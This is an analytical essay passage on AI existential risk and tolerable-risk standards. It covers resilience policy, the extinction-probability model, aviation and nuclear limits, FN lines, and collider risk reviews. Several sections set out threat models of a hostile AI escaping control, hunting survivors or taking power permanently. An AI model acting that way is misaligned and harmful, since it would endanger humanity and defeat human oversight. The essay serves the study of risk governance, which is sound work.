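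Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Such limits make sense if superintelligence is the danger, because governments can watch a few developers more easily than many. But if AI is a normal technology, the limits concentrate power in a few companies and leave many services dependent on one model and its flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle the choice.

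They would rather spend effort on stronger democratic institutions, technical expertise in government, early warning, incident reporting and defences against known threats. These would help whichever view of AI is right. They also favour competition and open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Some of what they call resilience could therefore increase existential risk if they are wrong about superintelligence.

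The essay also leaves out military AI. That is a serious omission here, because armed forces control some of the deadliest weapons, and a government at war may use a system before it has proved reliable on less important tasks.

### The position in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case more specific in May 2026, when they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore does not protect against misuse, and their case depends on defenders keeping up with attackers.

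They think defenders can. Software that automatically searches programs for flaws has outperformed unaided people for years. Attackers could download it for free, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. They do not expect an easy transition, and they list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems now at real risk. They also call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". That record weakens their case, because a government has to compare restrictions on AI companies with the resilience it is likely to build, which may be much less than it should build.

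The economy in 2026 partly supported their view of the pace of change. Thompson could still point to average growth and American unemployment below 5%. But AI adoption was much faster in software. Commenting on Anthropic's figures about the automation of its own work, Narayanan notes that within about a year, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams. He adds that they still needed engineers and that the benefits to software users remained unclear.

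For existential risk, the pace of change inside AI companies matters more than the pace in the wider economy. Hospitals and factories could take decades to adopt AI while a few companies used it to build much more capable systems. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. It also disputes that people could keep advanced systems under control without first giving them the right goals.

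In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor thought a gradual increase in automated AI research was more likely than a sudden breakthrough. Narayanan still doubts that superintelligence is close, but in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In his comment on Anthropic's figures, he wrote that the balance that keeps people in control "can break" with full recursive self-improvement. He thinks regulating this fully automated process would be better than limiting computing power.

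### Planning around distant forecasts

Another objection is that existential risk from AI is too distant to plan for usefully. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argue that the unknowns multiply the further ahead we forecast, which makes planning around them "impractical". They also argue that governments and researchers can address only so many problems, so focusing on extinction takes attention away from surveillance, disinformation and other harms that AI already causes. They support some research on extinction risk but do not want to make it a global priority.

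They also expect warning, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would continue to do so until mines, factories, shipping and power plants were fully automated. Richards and colleagues describe the steps towards such an economy as "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. RAND's researchers similarly listed an AI's ability to survive without human support among the conditions for extinction.

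The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the next ten years, which is within the planning period of many power stations and flood defences. A checkpoint is also useful only if someone monitors it and can stop what comes next. Arranging this is a form of preparedness that costs little compared with a programme designed around one detailed forecast. The checkpoints also apply mainly to extinction, because an AI system that still needed human workers could take power and keep them working.

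### A model with three factors

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, provide a way to work out how much general resilience can achieve. For a disaster to cause extinction, it has to start, spread worldwide despite efforts to contain it, and then kill the last survivors or prevent them from recovering. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

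Here c is the probability that the disaster starts, g is the probability that it becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that it causes extinction once it is global. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e. Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" more broadly, to include measures that lower all three.

Halving any factor halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they could halve the most times with the money available. A factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. The cheapest measures of each kind run out, so a large budget should normally cover prevention, response and resilience.

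The table uses invented figures, which give an engineered pandemic and a hostile AI system the same initial probability of causing extinction.

| | Starts (c) | Becomes global (g) | Causes extinction (e) | Total (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.40% |
| Pandemic, with food stocks and refuges | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Hostile AI | 1% | 50% | 80% | 0.40% |
| Hostile AI, with food stocks and refuges | 1% | 50% | 76% | 0.38% |
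| Hostile AI, with better cyber defence | 0.8% | 40% | 80% | 0.26% |
| Hostile AI, with controls on development | 0.5% | 50% | 80% | 0.20% |

Food stocks and refuges halve the risk from the pandemic but reduce the risk from hostile AI by only a twentieth. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the AI could find and attack the refuges. If it could release a pathogen but not pursue the survivors, the reduction would be closer to half.

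### Where ordinary resilience helps

Food reserves mainly lower e. They would matter after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption that ruined harvests for years. They would also matter after a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI's help, because people in hiding could avoid infection. The gain from building special refuges may be small, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already offer some protection. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of seven hazards that include nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, found no place on Earth resilient to all of them. Australia did best, and the most common advantages were isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems.

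Local power supplies and the ability to restart a grid lower g. In Kasirzadeh's story, they might have kept the blackouts from becoming a worldwide collapse. They would also make it easier to switch off a dangerous AI system, because a country would lose less by doing so if its hospitals and food supply could run without AI for several weeks.

Cyber defence can lower both c and g. An escaped AI system would need computers to run on and access to equipment, and it would probably exploit the same weaknesses as human attackers. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument for general measures, because a government can justify the spending as protection against ordinary crime alone.

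General resilience also helps indirectly. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources and better coordination when it faces a threat of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example on a much smaller scale. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft, happened after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights and caused congestion. Similarly, a country exhausted by a war or pandemic would respond badly to an AI emergency.

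### When the hazard looks for survivors

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a disaster an "agency risk" when someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Their example is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such an adversary could anticipate survival plans, wait for supplies to run out, or try a second method if the first failed. *No Place to Hide?* treats isolation as one of the main advantages, but none of the seven hazards in that review involves an enemy that hunts down the last survivors. Isolation would give less protection against such an enemy.

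A capable adversary could also weaken several defences at once by attacking the networks they share. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their analysis. The formula still holds, because g and e are conditional probabilities, but planners cannot take the values of g and e from pandemics or wars.

Their model also covers only extinction. For a permanent loss of control, the last factor would be the probability that people never regain power after AI systems have taken it worldwide. Stored food would hardly lower that probability, so most of the risk reduction would have to come from lowering c and g.

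### Which scenarios each case depends on

The case for general resilience is strongest where people misuse AI, where ordinary accidents spread through fragile systems, or where harms accumulate over years. It also applies to a misaligned system whose early failures are visible and limited. In all these scenarios, people have time to respond and no adversary can defeat every defence. But the case depends on governments building that resilience, which they have mostly not done so far.

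The case for separate planning depends on the possibility that a system could outmanoeuvre its overseers, or that a takeover could become permanent before people can reverse it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view behind many such fears into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Separate planning requires a realistic chance that automated research will produce a dangerous system faster than people can learn to control it, but not certainty about any of the three claims. It hardly needs the third, since a system could escape control in an economy that had changed little.

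Narayanan's exception for recursive self-improvement brings the two sides closer. He and Kapoor object most to government measures that anticipate unproven harms, restrict people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypass normal lawmaking. An emergency decree after a company had fully automated its AI research would bypass normal lawmaking, and might come too late. If a legislature passed a law beforehand that applied only to companies attempting such automation, the law would still anticipate unproven harms, but it would avoid the other two objections.

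## How do safety standards tighten as the possible death toll rises?

Lawmakers regulating fully automated AI research would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers in older industries have worked on that question for decades, and they usually hold that the worse an accident could be, the less often it may happen. They disagree about how fast the permitted frequency should fall as the possible death toll rises, and their limits differ enormously when the rules are extended to human extinction.

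### Aircraft failures

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, sorts failures in an airliner's systems into four grades of severity and sets a maximum probability for each.

| Grade | Effect of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
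| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion |

The FAA based the last figure on accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The FAA assumed that a design might contain 100 failures capable of destroying the aircraft, so it divided that rate by 100 to get a limit of one per billion flight hours for each failure.

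Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers combine parts whose failure rates they know and calculate how often those parts would fail together. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation doesn't hold if one broken pipe can disable both systems, because the failures are then not independent.

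The FAA's severity scale stops at the loss of the aircraft, so a jet with 50 seats and one with 500 have to meet the same limit.

### British nuclear limits and ALARP

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it, or taking it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, expect someone to control it properly, and want it reduced further where possible.

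The limits apply to the chance that a particular person will be killed in a given year. HSE considers it intolerable for any large industrial plant to expose a member of the public to a risk above 1 in 10,000, which was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For workers, who are paid to be there, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A risk below one in a million, roughly that of being electrocuted at home, is "broadly acceptable", and regulators would not normally ask for improvements that cost money. HSE added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations because designers could meet it.

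Between the upper and lower limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained how inspectors might judge this at chemical plants and other major hazard sites. It valued each death avoided at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that operators should spend up to 10 times the value of the benefit where the risk is close to intolerable.

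Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical works, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of being killed by it. Over 20 years, the expected toll is one death. A £5 million containment system would halve the risk, preventing half an expected death, worth £825,000. The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a factor of 10, the operator must spend up to ten times the benefit, or £8.25 million, so it must install the system. If each neighbour's risk were already down to one in a million a year, the same system would prevent a hundredth of an expected death, worth £16,500, and the operator could refuse to install it.

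The British government thinks the nuclear industry has taken this rule too far. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says that a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit, when the average person receives 2.6 millisieverts from all sources. The government kept the three categories of risk but promised a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" and an expert panel to clarify the categories for the nuclear industry. The taskforce that advised it had wanted to replace the "grossly disproportionate" test with one of simple proportionality. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the taskforce was following a court that had called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of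 September that some clarifications, including those on risk definitions, were more than 90 days late.

Limits on individual risk can be applied directly to extinction, because an event that kills everyone exposes each person to a risk equal to the event's probability. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, 100 times the British limit for the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the experts' median of 3% by 2100 is about 1 in 2,600 a year if spread evenly, which is also above the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would be tolerable only if AI companies had taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

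This comparison is lenient towards AI, because a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die together. HSE set its limit with the neighbours of one plant in mind. Across a population of 8 billion, an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year means 800,000 expected deaths a year.

### FN lines

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, explains why regulators also need a risk limit for society as a whole. If each car of a certain model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a technical failure that kills someone, 1,000 of them will cause about one death a century, while 10 million will cause 100 deaths a year. The risk to each driver is the same in both cases, but the public would probably demand action in the second.

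For accidents that could kill many people at once, the usual tool is the FN line:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

F(N) is the number of accidents per year that kill N or more people, and is normally much less than one. C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α is called the slope because it measures how steeply the limit falls on a graph with logarithmic scales, where the limit is a straight line.

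With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If only one kind of accident is possible at a site, and it kills exactly N people, the expected number of deaths a year at the limit is N × C/N = C, whether N is 10 or 10,000. TU Delft calls this risk neutral.

With a slope of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. The limit on yearly frequency is C/N², where N is the number of deaths and C is a constant. Expected deaths per year at the limit are N × C/N², or C/N, which falls as N rises. The Dutch use this slope for chemical plants and similar sites, with C set at 0.001. At any one site, an accident that kills ten or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

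*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, proposes a limit for only one death-toll threshold. An accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable under this proposal if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after a long investigation and some safety improvements. The limit is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, which others later applied elsewhere.

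HSE's single point does not set the slope of a line. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) explains that British industry relies on the later guidance on ALARP, which assumed a slope of 1 through that point and put the "broadly acceptable" boundary 100 times lower. The paper adds that none of these criteria is law, although companies that use their own usually have to show that theirs are at least as strict.

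To draw the line, one solves for C at the known point. This gives 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, for a slope of 1, and 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5, for a slope of 2. The table lists the highest permitted frequency per year.

| Deaths (N or more) | British point, slope 1 | British point, slope 2 | Dutch line, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250 million |
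| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 25 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

Two prosperous neighbours with similar industries already differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths.

### Extending the line to 8 billion deaths

If N is 8 billion, the slope 1 line permits

0.01 / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²

or 1.25 in a trillion a year. The slope 2 line permits

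0.5 / (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹

or about 8 in 10²¹ a year.

These lines were written for single industrial sites, not for extinction. HSE says its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying the rule to extinction means extrapolating from 50 deaths to 8 billion, a factor of 160 million, and no regulator has endorsed either result.

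The choice of slope matters far more than the choice of anchor. If ministers had tolerated the same frequency for 1,500 deaths at Canvey Island instead of 50, the slope 1 limit for extinction would be 30 times looser. Keeping the anchor at 50 deaths but moving from slope 1 to slope 2 makes the limit 160 million times stricter. The limit also depends on how many sites share the risk. TU Delft shows that the Dutch line follows from a national limit divided among about 1,000 installations. With only one installation, the same formula would give a C of 1 rather than 0.001. Anyone applying such a line to AI would have to decide whether it covered one system, one company or every developer in the world.

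Nobody could show that an AI project met either limit. A frequency of 1.25 in a trillion a year means once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. Humanity hasn't survived long enough to show that a risk is anywhere near that low, and any calculation that gave such a low figure would be much more likely to contain a mistake than to be right.

Nuclear engineers faced this problem at far less extreme probabilities. HSE warns against taking an estimate of one in a million for a reactor accident literally, because the analysts may have overlooked something. Its inspectors look for causes that could disable several protections at once. If two emergency pumps share an electricity supply, for example, inspectors may insist that one run on steam. They were especially wary of software, which has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. In 1992 HSE thought no one could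 justifiably claim that a computer-based safety system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and it required a simpler, hard-wired backup. Today's AI models are much harder to analyse than the software HSE had in mind.

The extended line is therefore no use as a working limit, and a limit for extinction needs its own justification. Extending the line does show how far apart the two kinds of reasoning are, since the superforecasters' estimate, the lowest of the tournament medians, is about 40 million times the slope 1 figure.

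### The objection from Evans and Verlander

Some risk analysts think FN lines are a bad way to make decisions even about chemical plants. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued that the lines lead to inconsistent decisions. A site fails if its curve of estimated accidents crosses the line anywhere, so the verdict depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line.

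Under the British point and a slope of 1, a site can pass even though its expected death toll is higher than that of a site that fails, as two invented examples show. At the first site, only one accident is possible, which would kill 50 people and happens on average once in 4,000 years. The site fails because the limit for 50 deaths is once in 5,000 years, although its expected toll is only 0.0125 deaths a year. The second site could have accidents of every size up to 5,000 deaths, and it passes because its curve runs just below the line the whole way. Adding up F(N) for every N from 1 to 5,000 gives an expected toll of about 0.09 deaths a year, about seven times that of the first site, and its largest accident would kill 100 times as many people.

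The rule also gives odd results when a decision involves chance. Suppose a company is considering two designs, one that would kill 50 people once in 4,000 years and another that would kill 500 people once in 40,000 years. Both designs fail the rule. If the company tosses a coin to choose between them, the overall chance of an accident killing 50 or more is about 1 in 7,300 a year, and the chance of one killing 500 or more is 1 in 80,000 a year. Both figures are under the line, so the plan passes, even though either design would fail on its own.

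Evans and Verlander preferred expected utility, in which analysts give each possible outcome a value for how bad it is, multiply that value by the outcome's probability, and add the results. This method accounts for the whole range of accidents and can still treat large ones as especially bad.

Regulators don't treat the lines as strict limits, which partly answers the objection that they are inconsistent. HSE concedes that the method has drawbacks but considers it helpful "in the absence of much else", and describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. According to TU Delft, Dutch authorities may approve a site that exceeds the line if they give reasons, and must also justify the risk from a site that stays below it. Some inconsistency is tolerable in a rule that only prompts officials to look harder, but less so in one that decides the matter by itself, as a legal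 limit on AI presumably would.

Dutch engineers have also proposed a national test that uses more than a single point on a site's curve. They take the expected number of deaths a year, add three times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the toll could vary, and compare the total with a limit. A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths have the same expected toll, but the second counts as worse because its standard deviation is ten times larger. The test still assumes that large accidents deserve extra weight, which is disputed.

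### Is a death in a large accident worse?

A slope of 2 implies that preventing one death in a disaster is worth more than preventing one death on the road. The usual justification is that the public feels this way. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes official guidance that decisions about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

Large accidents also do harm that a count of deaths leaves out, which is an argument for stricter standards that does not rely on feelings. HSE noted that an accident approaching the size of Chernobyl would make land and buildings unusable and cause long-term economic damage, and that the flooding of London would have catastrophic effects well beyond the drownings.

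The argument against giving large accidents extra weight is that everyone's life matters equally, however many others die at the same time. Suppose £10 million could prevent either one expected death in a chemical explosion or five in ordinary accidents at work. If a regulator gave enough extra weight to the explosion, it would spend the money there, and four more people would be expected to die. HSE moved towards this view. In later guidance, it reported that researchers had questioned the use of a formula for aversion to large accidents, and it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

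For industrial accidents, the case is stronger for counting each death equally, however many people die at once. Analysts can add the cost of ruined land or a damaged economy to the calculation directly, where others can check it, instead of folding it into an exponent that gives extra weight to deaths in larger accidents. Public dread is a reason for politicians to explain a risk well, but it doesn't justify a standard that saves fewer lives overall.

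Extinction is different because the main reason to give it extra weight is the loss of everything that might have followed, as Parfit argued. An FN line with an ordinary slope cannot reflect this. Humanity might recover from 7.92 billion deaths but not from 8 billion, yet the permitted frequency for the larger toll is only 1% lower at slope 1 and 2% lower at slope 2. Someone who agrees with Parfit would want the line to drop suddenly at the point of extinction.

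FN lines also don't cover a permanent loss of control in which people survive. If AI systems took power without killing anyone, N would be zero, and no FN line would rule out such a takeover at any frequency.

The British limits also rest on written principles that go beyond the formula. HSE says its framework requires stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, taking into account whether the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. Where evidence is poor, HSE may give more weight to the severity of the consequences than to their likelihood. It also believes that society regards some consequences as "too extreme" to risk, however unlikely, and it allows regulators to consider a ban where the benefits cannot justify the danger.

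## What probability of extinction could be acceptable?

HSE did not say how unlikely such a consequence must be before society could risk it, and hardly anyone has tried to set an acceptable probability for human extinction. The first to do so were physicists who had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the world.

### The first atomic bomb

During the Second World War, American physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to start a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They could not test this safely, so they relied on calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations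 put the chance slightly below that. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

Those calculations may never have produced a probability. Adrian Kent, a physicist at the University of Cambridge, points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the physicists' report gives strong reasons why the reaction would not spread, but no figure for the risk. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the bomb, about Compton's number. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, but in 1976 he called it "simply impossible".

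Kent still thinks Compton probably meant what Buck reported, because Compton never corrected it. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, so he apparently thought even the war could not justify exceeding his limit.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on companies building superintelligence to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reported that he had calculated a 90% chance that such a system would threaten humanity. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines the constant in the same way but gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's. If Bethe was right, the bomb is a weak precedent for AI, because its designers used well-understood physics to rule out a danger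 and AI researchers have no comparable theory.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Some people feared that it might create "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet. Theory made this look very unlikely, but physicists also wanted evidence that depended less on theory, so they looked to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years.

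The laboratory's director appointed a committee to review the danger. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, reported that the Moon had survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, caused by cosmic rays hitting its surface, whereas Brookhaven would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noted that the Moon's survival might not show that a collider is safe. A strangelet made on the Moon would fly off at great speed and probably break up, whereas a collider might make one that was almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.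 They calculated that the collider had a chance below 2 in 100 million of destroying the Earth in its planned ten years. They called this a "safe and stringent upper bound" and concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years.

Kent thought this conclusion was wrong. A bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 in a billion a year, which adds up to one expected catastrophe in 500 million years. The evidence therefore could not rule out a high chance of destroying the Earth within that time. Even for ten years, with 6 billion people alive, the bound allowed

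6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. He assumed that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and that people are averse to gambling with lives. On those assumptions, a risk of extinction with an expected death toll of 120 is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists who derived the bound, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

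Some of the reassurance in the committee's first report had an even weaker basis. The report said one set of assumptions left "a comfortable margin of error", but Kent calculated that under those assumptions the lunar evidence allowed a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the collider would destroy the Earth. After Kent complained, the committee removed such remarks and said it would not try to decide what limit on the risk was acceptable. Kent adds, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that the committee accepted that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate all the bounds based on observation.

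The 120 deaths are an upper bound, and Kent accepted that the true number could be zero. The committee also thought the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. But Kent rightly objected to treating the bound as sufficient reassurance.

### Kent's limit

Kent then worked out what limit would be consistent with an existing safety policy, the rules for solid nuclear waste set by Britain's National Radiological Protection Board. The board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to health until it was below one in a million a year. The figure applied to the people most at risk from a site, usually between a few and a few hundred. Kent noted that the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and he took five as a representative number.

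A one-in-a-million chance of killing five people amounts to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. If killing 6 billion people is at least 6 billion times as bad as killing one, the probability of doing so has to be low enough that the expected toll is no higher:

p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶

Kent rounds this to 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. He says the acceptable risk should be far lower, because people are averse to very large losses.

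Kent also calculated a limit that counts future generations. If 10 billion people were alive at any given time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, extinction today would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the number he had counted before, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. He acknowledges that including future generations is controversial.

Kent's figure depends heavily on how one reads the radiation rule. If the rule limits each person's risk, it would permit a one-in-a-million chance of extinction every year, which is a billion times looser than his figure. Kent instead treats it as a limit on an accident with five victims, then tightens it in proportion to the death toll, as an FN line with a slope of 1 does. Rules on nuclear waste are also unusually strict. His figure is therefore best understood as a challenge to regulators who would accept a higher risk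 of extinction to explain why they hold nuclear waste to a much stricter standard.

Kent considered several objections, including that his calculation ignores benefits. He thought this partly fair, since a discovery in physics might one day save many lives, but argued that a benefit can only justify a risk, not make it negligible. Another objection was that such strict limits would stop progress. Kent replied that nobody had yet tried to meet them, and that more research beforehand, and perhaps a few cautious trials, could almost certainly have reduced the bounds for Brookhaven a great deal.

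Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test". An artificial risk would pass if it were smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent put at about one in a billion a year. Kent was not persuaded, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by saying that everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years anyway.

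### Who should set the limit

Kent wanted governments and scientists to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment. Well before an experiment began, researchers would study whether it met those limits, and experts with no stake in it would join the debate. At Brookhaven, the laboratory chose the reviewers, who published their report only months before the planned start. Kent understood that the government's permission had relied partly on the first version of the report, and he knew of no attempt to seek permission again after the reviewers revised it.

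Compton had avoided outside scrutiny altogether on another occasion. His team built the first nuclear reactor, in the middle of Chicago, knowing that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Compton chose not to tell the university's president, a lawyer, because he believed the only possible answer was no.

AI experts without a stake in the decision would be hard to find. Many of those who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and others have campaigned for years to slow AI development. But choosing a limit on the risk requires less technical knowledge than checking whether a system meets it. Legislators could choose the limit after a public debate and leave the checking to specialists.

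In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers whether everyone at risk should have to consent. He concludes that the medical rule of informed consent does not transfer well, because giving each person a veto would block almost any large project. But he argues that AI companies still need democratic consent from voters who know about the danger, and that they do not have it.

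### When the safety argument may be wrong

A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is of little use if nobody can measure so small a risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows why a calculation alone cannot measure it. A safety report's estimate applies only if the report's argument is sound, so readers of any very low estimate have to add the risk from a possible error in the argument.

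The bound by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Suppose that, if the argument were flawed, the collider would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The total risk would be

(2 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.997) + (0.001 × 0.003) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

or three in a million, about 150 times the published bound. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the theoretical case against strangelets may justify a much lower figure. But it would have to be below about 1 in 150,000 for the possibility of error to add less risk than the bound itself.

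In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The physicists had not allowed for the fact that only survivors can examine the record. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, and their upper bound on the risk, 10⁻¹² a year, was still 1,000 times Kent's limit.

Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculation. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The scientists understood the theory and knew that a mistake could be dangerous.

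Serious errors are also fairly common in published research. One statistical study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since a paper can be wrong without anyone retracting it.

They answer the objection that their argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that people should trust a report's figure of one in a billion. If there is a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average is still about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's estimate. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that nobody knows of a way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end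 the world, and the two possibilities cancel out.

Several independent arguments can reduce the risk of error. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that such a black hole would evaporate. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. If both of those arguments failed, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that can only be conditional on the physics being right.

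### Limits proposed for AI

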